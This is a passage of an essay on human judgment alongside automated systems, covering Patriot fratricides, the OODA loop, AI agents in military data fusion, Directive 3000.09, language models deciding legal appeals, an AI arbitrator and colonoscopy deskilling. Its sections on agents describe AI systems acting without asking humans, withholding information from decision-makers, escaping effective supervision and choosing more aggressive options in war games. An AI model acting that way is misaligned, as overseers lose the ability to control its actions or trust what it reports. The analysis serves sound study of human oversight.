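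Hawley warned against blaming the crews too much. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training didn't cover this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, with little attention to whether people could do it.

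Automation bias seems an incomplete explanation for the loss of the Tornado, because a biased operator disregards evidence that the machine is wrong, and this crew had almost none. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, overrode a risk score and did worse than the score would have done. In both cases, the person making the final decision had little useful information that the machine lacked. Telling a crew in that position to be more sceptical would save some aircraft but also let some real missiles through.

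Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, which made the crews' task harder still. American Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the war, so 18 per cent of engagements were mistakes. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which works out to roughly one mistake per 20,000 flights. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, a system can be right about nearly all of them and still be wrong almost one time in five when it fires.

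The board nevertheless judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or deaths. It thought a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation, but that this mode suited the war badly, and it recommended giving operators more control. More control helps only if operators can use it. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he doubts that even well-trained people can reliably supervise such a system for long periods.

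Removing the machine's authority also created a risk that missiles would get through. After the second incident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask for it. Hawley believes the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

People also disagreed about who should answer for the deaths. The Army's board wanted a formal reprimand for the officer who had given the order about the launchers, because he could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the pilot's father, a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he didn't hold "these young men responsible". The officer was the easiest person to identify, but a reprimand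 would have made him answer for the choices of designers and trainers as well as his own. Better equipment did not remove the underlying difficulty. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down another F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Boyd's loop in its simple and full forms

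Military writers usually analyse such decisions with the OODA loop, which the American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd developed. In its simple form, a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. Whoever completes the loop faster creates problems faster than the enemy can deal with them.

The Patriot, as described in *Patriot Wars*, fits the observe, orient, decide and act loop fairly well. The radar detects and classifies an object, and people add information from other sources (observe). The crew works out whether the object is hostile and applies the rules of engagement (orient). In semi-automatic mode the system can't fire until a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it (decide). The interceptor then flies to its target, and the operator can still abort it on the way (act).

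Boyd's full version, presented in 1995, is less tidy and puts orientation at the centre. Orientation consists of a person's images and impressions of the world, formed by heredity, culture, experience and unfolding events. Boyd wrote, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". The results of action then alter the orientation. For example, a ferry captain who was once caught out by wind against tide will look at the tide table before the wind gauge, and may have half decided to stay in port before reading either.

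Goldfarb and Lindsay use the simple form of the decision loop, identifying "observe" with data, "orient" with prediction and "decide" with judgment. If that is right, an army can give orientation to software and leave judgment with its officers, because the software finishes its work and passes on a result. The army's main concerns should then be how accurate the result is and whether the officers know what they want to achieve.

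Johnson follows Boyd and concludes that nobody can separate the steps so cleanly. Software that classifies radar tracks also affects what the crew looks for next and how urgent the situation feels. He expects the line between machine prediction and human judgment to blur, so he doubts that armies can contain AI's effects by restricting it to prediction or minor tactical decisions. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that an AI system has power over people when it selects the information they see without disclosing what it left out.

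The Tornado inquiry supports Boyd on this point. The computer's classification was wrong, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would call a prediction failure. But training had also shaped what the crew expected and how long they thought they could safely wait. By the time they reached the "decide" step, the symbol on the screen and their learned habits had left them little to decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that they never claimed the phases were separate in practice, and that bad rules of engagement are bad judgment exercised earlier. That is fair, but it means an officer can still carry out the "decide" step while exercising little judgment.

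Johnson goes further and argues that machines can't orient themselves in war, because they lack intuition, empathy and an understanding of the wider situation. His evidence for this is weaker. Much of it concerns algorithms trained on fixed data and then used in changing conditions. He also reports that critics find Boyd's theory vague and hard to test, and he defends it as a helpful analogy. Although an analogy can suggest that observing, orienting and deciding are entangled, it can't show that a machine is unable to do all three together.

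### Cheaper prediction and the demand for judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay class payroll as an easy task to automate and targeting as a risky one. They don't recommend automating every military task that involves prediction.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment defined in advance | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
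| Judgment difficult | People and machines should work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

A Patriot battery's task can move from one cell of the table to another without warning. When the battery tracks an ordinary ballistic missile, it has good data and a clear instruction to destroy the missile. When an aircraft with a dead transponder descends towards the same battery, the instruction is just as clear but the data are poor. This is dangerous because the screen may look much the same in both cases. Somebody has to notice the change, which is a matter of framing and has to happen before the table can be applied.

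Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that human judgment becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier, because an army with more predictions has more decisions to make about how to use them. They find the same pattern in military history. Machines first took over much of the acting, with engines and long-range guns, and later much of the observing, with sensors and digital networks. AI is now doing the same with orientation. Each earlier change put pressure on the other parts of the loop and often created more work for people there. They expect that even junior soldiers will need to understand local politics and recognise when a system's data have become unreliable.

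Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to notice that military AI depends on human judgment. If AI becomes good at solving a particular military problem, a clever opponent will try to change the problem. Opponents may also spread disinformation or stir up moral controversy to divide the people whose judgment directs the machines. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, the opposite of what many of its advocates promise.

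The economic argument about the value of judgment is persuasive, but it doesn't show that anyone will have time to exercise it. In the payoff model that Goldfarb helped develop for cases like the bank's, prediction loses its value if thinking takes too long. In that one minute, the judgment of the crew that shot down the Tornado would have been extremely valuable. But an organisation can respond to cheaper prediction by spending less on judgment, even when it ought to spend more. The Army had bought a machine that could classify tracks quickly, but not the longer training or the communications that the crew needed to use the result. According to Hawley, it had even reduced operators' training and experience after the first Gulf War.

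### When an agent interprets the order

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before armies could give software a goal in ordinary language. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that AI agents built on language models change who does the orienting. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic concentrates on an early step, data fusion, in which analysts or software combine reports from many sensors into one picture.

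Suppose a commander asks an AI agent to find out which of several trucks, if any, is holding a hostage. The agent breaks this goal into smaller ones and ranks them. It can send a drone for a closer look without asking anyone. If video shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", it has to decide whether they are the same group. It may also accept a less certain identification because its memory records that shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time. Davidovic calls these four abilities goal-orientedness, initiative, interpretation and dynamic memory. They make agents attractive because conventional systems depend on programmers to anticipate and specify their goals.

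AI agents also take decisions away from people. Programmers used to decide in advance when a system had to consult a human. An agent can decide this for itself, and even if its developers write a rule, a language model may have to interpret it. Of the four jobs, the agent does much of the framing and applying, and part of the valuing if it decides how much certainty is enough.

Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must be part of the explanation of why a particular outcome occurred. She thinks most supporters of human control could accept this standard. Data fusion largely explains why an army strikes one target and not another, so if an agent does the fusion, she thinks involving a human later will usually not meet the standard.

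One view is that people exercise judgment while they develop and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people needn't decide at every step. But an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans as its memory grows can stray so far from its developers' intentions that those intentions no longer explain its actions.

Another is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She takes this more seriously, but an agent sorts through far too much information for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need a second agent to watch the first. The person would then be judging whether the second agent was working properly rather than whether a truck contains a hostage. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

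The last objection Davidovic considers is that a human still approves the strike. She compares this to a case in which a police officer gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that confirms the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, mainly because of what the officer left out. Davidovic concludes that a final human sign-off on an agent's selection of data is "little more than window-dressing".

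The story is effective, but prosecutors have always depended on what the police choose to tell them, and commanders on what analysts choose to tell them. That dependence alone doesn't show that human judgment has disappeared. But a human analyst also exercises judgment, and somebody can later ask him why he left a report out. Davidovic's real complaint is that when an agent does this work, there may be nobody at that step to ask.

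The Tornado case shows that human approval could mean very little long before language models. But investigators in that case could find the classification criteria, see that they were too broad, and say how they should have been written. They might find no comparable list inside an agent that had weighed a drone's video against its memory of an earlier mission. On the other hand, a crew could ask an agent what else the object might be, which is roughly what instructors taught Patriot operators to do with their own system after 2003. That would support human judgment if the agent's answers were reliable and the crew had time to read them. Much of Davidovic's argument rests on plausible examples of what agents could do, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have adopted them.

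The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, promises to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic considers a ban on agents for data fusion unrealistic. She instead recommends better testing, some safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them, and limits on how remote human judgment may be from the outcome. She also wants governments to stop treating human involvement as their main protection where it can't be effective, because relying on it distracts them from protections that might work.

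### Deciding before the loop starts

If people can't exercise judgment during an engagement, they may be able to do so beforehand. White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks American forces are already moving in that direction without quite noticing. He describes three stages. First, software merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, as when an F-35 combines its sensors' data into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, it anticipates what the enemy will do. Finally, deciding disappears as a separate step, and the system acts if its confidence score for a prediction passes a threshold.

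White calls this last stage "predict-act". The commander sets in advance the confidence level the system must reach before it fires, rather than deciding whether to fire at each object. She might require near-certainty during a tense stand-off and accept less during a mass missile attack. This is prespecified judgment, with a threshold like the one the bank used for card payments.

White doesn't point out that the last of his stages is also the oldest. His examples include ship defences such as Aegis and Phalanx, and the Patriot's automatic mode already worked in much the same way against Iraqi missiles in 1991. The same arrangement is now spreading from defence to attack. He cites Ukrainian drones that complete their final approach to a target on their own when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

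A confidence threshold is only as good as the confidence score, and scores can mislead when conditions change. To use invented figures, a system might correctly flag 99.9 per cent of missiles and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of aircraft. If its developers test it on equal numbers of each, 99.9 per cent of its flags will be correct. If it is then used where there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, about the ratio in Iraq, it will wrongly flag about four aircraft for each missile, and only about 20 per cent of its flags will be correct. Unless somebody adjusts the score for the new conditions, a commander who demands 99 per cent confidence may get far less, however carefully she did the valuing, because she still relied on other people's framing.

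A reader who commented on White's article made a similar point using Boyd's decision loop. The reader argued that a fused picture on a visor only improves observation, and that calling it recognition leaves out orientation. On this view, a confidence score is "calcified history" because it carries assumptions about the enemy that people made months or years before the fighting.

White knows that such systems could fail if an enemy fed them false signals or if events were unlike anything in their training data. He worries most about two automated forces reacting to each other. In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, competing trading programs erased roughly a trillion dollars of value in minutes. He fears that a sensor fault could start a similar exchange between nuclear powers before any leader knew there was a crisis.

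His remedies therefore go beyond setting thresholds. He wants systems to respond to uncertainty with restraint by default, and special teams to try to deceive their own side's AI before an enemy does. He also wants staff to be tested at random on reconstructing by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan, so that they keep the ability to question it. These measures seem sensible, but the random tests would help mostly with plans that take hours or days, because nobody could reconstruct a Patriot's classification by hand in a minute.

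### Language models and human experts in a war game

Commanders who delegate more than a single threshold also need to know what priorities an AI system would act on in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues studied this by having 214 national security experts play a war game in teams and giving language models the same scenario, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In some runs the model chose directly for a whole team, and in others it first simulated a discussion among the players.

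The models and the experts broadly agreed on the overall approach but differed significantly over particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results varied with the model and the instructions. The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths didn't significantly change the models' choices.

That last result is troubling for anyone who hopes to delegate by telling a model what to care about, since these models apparently made little use of the description of people's values they were given. Their broad agreement with experts is only modest reassurance, because one unusual action may be enough to start a war. But the experts were playing a game too, so the comparison doesn't show which choices were wiser. The models were also from the GPT-4 generation, which developers have replaced several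 times since, and current models might respond quite differently to the same descriptions.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main American policy on these questions is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

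The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, or require a person to approve each target. A commander may be able to comply by deciding carefully when and where to activate such a weapon, and against what kinds of target. Much of the directive's practical effect comes from its other requirements. Developers must test weapons realistically and give trained operators controls they can readily understand, which might have prevented the confusion about what "ready" meant. Many autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and before use. But officials can waive this review in an urgent case, and it doesn't apply to some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks that leave as little time to respond as a Patriot crew has.

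The directive may not cover an agent that only combines intelligence reports, because such an agent doesn't fire weapons. If Davidovic is right, much of the judgment now takes place in combining those reports. The word "judgment" offers limited protection even for systems the directive does cover. Air defence systems had already operated for about twenty years under a similar requirement for "positive human control". In Hawley's experience, officials considered that requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

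The 2023 version was still the reference point in 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the 2023 definitions because people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. International negotiators have a similar problem. Their December 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Davidovic notes that states can agree on such phrases while disagreeing about what they require. Meanwhile, defence secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

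The directive limits what the Pentagon does with weapons, but it leaves open whether a supplier may set stricter limits. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, disputed this in 2026. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to put it to every lawful use. Because the directive permits some weapons that choose their own targets, "every lawful use" could include killing without human involvement.

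The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called this "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*), finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

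The two sides disagreed partly about machines and partly about who should make the value judgments. The Pentagon can argue that elected governments and their officers answer for how a country fights, and that a private company shouldn't overrule them on a lawful operation. A company can argue that it knows better than its customers how its model fails, and that it shares responsibility for what it sells. Neither position solves the Tornado crew's problem. A contract can require a human decision before every strike, and a directive can require the weapon to allow for one, but the person deciding still needs enough time and information to reach a different answer from the machine's.

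## An appeal decided by judges and by language models

A judge who hears an appeal usually has time, a full written record, and lawyers arguing for both sides, all of which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. Much of her work is deciding whether a statute and some earlier decisions apply to the case. Researchers have given the same appeal to federal judges, law students and language models, so we can compare how they do this work.

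### One appeal in four versions

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested 32 US federal judges during a programme at Harvard. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had sentenced the most senior general of a neighbouring country to 27 years in prison for aiding and abetting war crimes. He had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. Both sides agreed that he had not aimed his help at the killings in particular, so the appeal depended on whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it.

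The case closely followed a real one, in which the tribunal acquitted the general in 2013 because of this requirement. The tribunal then rejected the requirement in another case in 2014.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier decision that rejected the requirement, which favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that accepted it, which favoured acquittal. According to the *Online Appendix*, one defendant, a Croat named Ante Horvat, deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. The other, a Serb named Borislav Vuković, told the court his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The men's statements after the war have little bearing on whether they aided the crimes.

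The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, who upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools and found that the precedent influenced them but the defendant's character did not. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tried a version of the case on 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent.

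In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. It decided each of the four versions 25 times, for 100 decisions in total. The trial judgment was too long for the model to process in full, so it worked from summaries it had generated beforehand. Like the students, GPT-4o responded to the precedent but not to sympathy. The percentages below are calculated from the results in the journal version of *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026).

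| Version of the appeal | Judges upholding the conviction | Students upholding it | GPT-4o runs upholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat, precedent favours conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković, precedent favours conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat, precedent favours acquittal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković, precedent favours acquittal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Nearly all the judges' sympathy for Horvat appears in the first row. When the precedent favoured acquittal, they treated the two men almost alike. They also upheld Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent favoured him as when it was against him, which is hard to explain under any theory of judging. The smallest group contained only six judges, so much of this may be due to chance.

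GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than the summary suggests. When the precedent favoured acquittal, it still upheld the conviction in 38 of 50 runs. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards upholding decisions, since appeal courts uphold most of those they review. They also point out that 100 runs of one model show how stable its answers are, and are not like the decisions of 100 judges. When they repeated the runs later with the same settings, 24 came out differently.

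### Newer models and a car accident

GPT-4o is now an old model. In the journal version, Posner and Saran report 14 further repetitions of the appeal, using several models at different settings. In 12 of them, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exceptions were the two with GPT-4.1. A few newer models did respond to sympathy, though one of them was harder on Horvat than on Vuković. Gemini 3 Pro responded only to precedent. Its rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. A model that followed the precedent almost every time would differ from the judges by roughly 60 points.

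A second experiment used a more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern the damages for a woman badly hurt in a car accident. Her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her to recover all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota used a looser standard that favoured the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both driver and passenger lived.

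The judges reached the answer that the experimenters considered correct 52 per cent of the time, and this time sympathy made no detectable difference. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-5, which reached that answer in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92, GPT-4o at 90, o4-mini at 79, Llama 4 Maverick at 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 at 50. The most advanced models tested followed the law most strictly, though OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.

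When the judges departed from the experimenters' answer key, they tended to avoid the Kansas cap. They chose it in 31 per cent of their cases, although the key called for it in 46 per cent. They avoided it more under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to take half a million dollars from a badly injured woman. Many judges outside the experiment share that view. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, including Kansas's in 2019, after the experiment. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. If it has more than one, some of the judges' "errors" were permissible decisions.

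### Did the model apply the law better?

One reading of these results is that the models applied the law better than the judges did. This reading depends on what lawyers call formalism, the view that judges should decide cases by the legal materials alone and that people with the same legal claim should get the same result whether or not the judge likes them. On this reading, the judges who freed Horvat made the kind of mistake that a risk score might have prevented in a bail court.

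The war-crimes appeal supports this only in part. The precedents did not bind the judges, and a competent lawyer could find reasons not to follow either one. Several judges who upheld convictions contrary to the precedent explained that the tribunal had mentioned specific direction only while defining another basis for guilt. A judge who makes this respectable legal argument is applying the law, even though her decision counts as a departure from precedent in the experiment.

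The other reading is that the models could not tell when to depart from the law. It assumes that part of a judge's job is to depart from a rule when following it would be unjust or absurd, and that experienced judges can recognise such cases. Legal realists have long argued that judges do depart from rules for moral and practical reasons, and many of them think the law works better as a result. Posner and Saran lean towards this reading. They argue that if GPT-4o was a better judge than the human judges, so were the students, and hardly anyone wants students to replace judges.

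This argument is weaker than they suggest. Students could be better at one narrow task, such as ignoring a defendant's charm, and worse at running a trial or handling an unfamiliar kind of dispute. Horvat's regret is also not a good reason to acquit him, though it might be a reason for a shorter sentence. The damages cap is a much better example of a rule that a thoughtful judge might want to avoid applying.

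"Lacked the capacity" may also be the wrong description, because GPT-4o could give reasons for bending the law even though it didn't act on them. Posner and Saran had it read Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped cavers who kill and eat a companion, in which five fictional judges reach different conclusions for different philosophical reasons. They then asked how each judge would decide Horvat's appeal. GPT-4o predicted that two would acquit him, and gave plausible moral and practical reasons. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide for itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

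The written reasons don't settle the matter either. GPT-4o cited the precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for the judges. Spamann and Klöhn report that no judge mentioned the defendant's characteristics, although one who upheld Horvat's conviction dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". If sympathy influenced the other judges, they did not say so and may not have known it.

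A better test would separate good reasons for an exception from merely moving ones. For example, two people might each file an appeal three days late under a rule that mentions no exceptions. The first was late because a court clerk gave her the wrong date. The second forgot, but she is a retired nurse who brought up two orphaned nephews. Experienced lawyers would first say which appeals deserve to go ahead, without knowing how anyone else had decided. The experimenters would then give many such pairs to judges and models, and tell both that they may excuse lateness.

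If the models excused the person whom the clerk misled but not the nurse, that would suggest they could recognise a real exception, and the judges' leniency towards Horvat would look more like bias. If the models refused both, the experimenters could ask them which person had the stronger claim. A model that answered correctly could tell the cases apart but did not decide them accordingly, which developers might be able to change. If the judges excused the nurse as readily as the other person, their departures would be poor evidence of wisdom.

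It is difficult to get lawyers to agree on whether courts should add exceptions to the law. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a judge gave a prisoner three more days to appeal than the law allowed. The prisoner filed within the judge's deadline, but the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that his appeal was too late. A convinced formalist would say that only the legislature should add exceptions, and no experiment could disprove this view, because it is about what courts are for.

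The choice of benchmark can determine the result of such comparisons in advance. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences with the average sentence given by a group of judges, and finds that every model tested came closer to that average than the judges did. This is good evidence that the models were consistent. But a judge who departs from the average because she thinks a defendant deserves unusual treatment scores worse on this measure, whether or not she is right.

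### Why applying can't be rules all the way down

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that no set of rules is enough for judgment. He observed that a doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. His reasoning is a regress argument, in which the same demand recurs without end. Horvat's appeal can illustrate the steps.

1. The statute punishes anyone who aids a war crime. A judge must decide whether sending shells to an army that is bombarding civilians counts as aiding.
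2. Suppose another rule tells her to follow the tribunal's earlier decisions on the point. She must now decide whether the earlier case really is a decision on this point.
3. A further rule might say that remarks a court did not need for its result don't bind later courts. She must then decide whether the court needed this remark.
4. Each new rule has to be applied in its turn. If applying a rule always required another rule, she could never reach a decision.
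5. Judges do reach decisions. At some point, therefore, they apply a rule without a further rule to tell them how, and the skill of applying cannot consist wholly of rules.

Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn as a set of instructions. He thought that examples sharpen it.

The argument seems sound, but it rules out only consulting a rule at every step. It leaves open whether some law describes what the judge's brain is doing. The brain could conform to such a law without the judge consulting it, just as a falling stone conforms to a law of physics. Even a payroll program avoids the regress, because the computer's circuits carry out each instruction without needing a further instruction for how to do it. The program's weakness is that programmers must write a rule for each new exception, such as the lathe operator in hospital.

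Developers train a language model on an enormous number of texts, adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve its output. They don't write down for it what counts as aiding a crime, and when it later classifies a new set of facts, it need not look up a rule. Learning this way is much closer to how Kant thought people acquire judgment, through practice and examples, than to following a rulebook. His argument against the hope of writing down everything a judge needs therefore hardly applies to systems that learn.

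A language model computes its output by fixed arithmetic. This arithmetic describes how the model works, as a law about nerve cells might describe how a judge's brain works, but it isn't a rule the model applies in deciding whether Horvat aided a crime. List's reply to a similar objection about agency therefore also answers the objection that the model is still following rules.

Posner and Saran's attempts to change GPT-4o's behaviour fit Kant's point rather well. Their instruction to decide like a legal realist was a rule for applying rules. The model reached the same verdict but explained it less legalistically, in terms of justice and the realities of war. It had to apply the new instruction too, and did so in line with tendencies it already had.

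This suggests that the regress ends in a trained disposition, a settled tendency, learned from examples and correction, to treat new cases in a certain way. Law students develop one by reading hundreds of decided cases and having teachers challenge their answers. Machines can have one too, and the newer models' consistency on the car accident case is strong evidence that some do.

But a disposition can be firm and still produce wrong answers. Saul Kripke argued in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein that a person's dispositions include tendencies to make mistakes, so they can't by themselves determine what the correct answer is. GPT-4.1, for example, always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it favoured the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's own law required. As a result, it reached the wrong answer in every Wyoming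 case.

Such a tendency becomes a skill when somebody can notice its errors and correct them. Higher courts reverse judges, colleagues dissent, and losing lawyers complain. Developers can retrain a model once they discover the pattern in its mistakes. A user can also point out a mistake during a conversation, but that may not affect the next case. Smith would add that a system with nothing at stake is still only reckoning, however well others correct it.

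Kant later distinguished two kinds of judgment: deciding whether a case falls under a rule we already have, and looking for a rule that suits a case when we have none. The regress argument concerns the first kind. A judge who decides that an old rule is unjust to an injured woman and works out a better one is doing something closer to the second. A model could therefore apply existing rules as well as any judge and still be poor at seeing when the law should change.

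### An arbitrator's draft

A machine already makes the first decision in some real disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR), which administers private alternatives to court, opened an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone, according to its announcement (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025) reports that using it is voluntary and that AAA-ICDR trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* notes that the first version excludes oral hearings and complex facts, so the system never has to decide whether a witness is lying.

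The parties submit their documents and check the system's summaries of their claims. The system then identifies the main issues and produces an analysis, which the parties can also correct. As an AAA-ICDR fact sheet (2025) explains, the system applies the law and drafts an award, which a specially trained human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues.

AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises this as "100% Human Judgment". A human does sign the award, but the machine does much of the framing by picking out the issues, and it makes the first attempt at applying the law. The human arbitrator is responsible for the award and can change any of it, but she starts from a proposed result, which may influence her. Bail judges in Kentucky shifted their decisions towards a recommendation even when it contained no new information. The parties' review is a real safeguard here, because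 a contractor has a strong incentive to notice if the summary leaves out his best invoice. There is no equivalent review when an AI agent picks out intelligence reports for a commander.

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner mentioned the association's system. He expects judges to rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes, but for close cases he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." An arbitrator's signature gives the parties a person to argue with, but their ability to challenge the decision is limited because American courts seldom reopen an award just because the arbitrator misread the law.

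AAA-ICDR claims cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and decisions 20 to 25 per cent faster. Troutman Pepper Locke describes such figures as expected savings, and they do not measure whether the awards are right. No results from decided cases seem to have appeared by late 2026. The most useful figure would be how often the arbitrator changes the draft's winner or the amount awarded. A rate close to zero, however, could mean either that the drafts are very good or that the arbitrators have stopped looking for mistakes. The association could find out which by asking other arbitrators to decide a sample of the same disputes without seeing the draft.

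## Colonoscopy with AI assistance: what happens to the skill of the person who stays in the loop

Colonoscopy offers some of the best evidence on whether people who review a machine's work keep the skill they need to review it, because doctors already use AI for the procedure and hospitals record how often doctors find polyps. The same question arises for an arbitrator who reviews a machine's draft awards. She can catch its mistakes only if she knows how to decide such disputes herself, which she learned by deciding them. If machines write every draft from now on, she may get out of practice, and her successor may never learn.

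In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera, checks each marked spot and chooses what to remove. The software takes over part of the prediction, while the doctor keeps all four jobs of judgment.

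### Nineteen doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it in late 2021. The doctors still did some colonoscopies unassisted after that because the centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

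Before the AI arrived, endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies, or 22.4 per cent. This was a fall of six points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

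The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers could adjust for the new patients' age, but not for every difference between them and the earlier patients. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the study had no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

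Chance could also explain part of the fall, because an unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by a lower one. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, dropped by 12.1 points. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. But the same pattern would appear if the best doctors had the most skill to lose.

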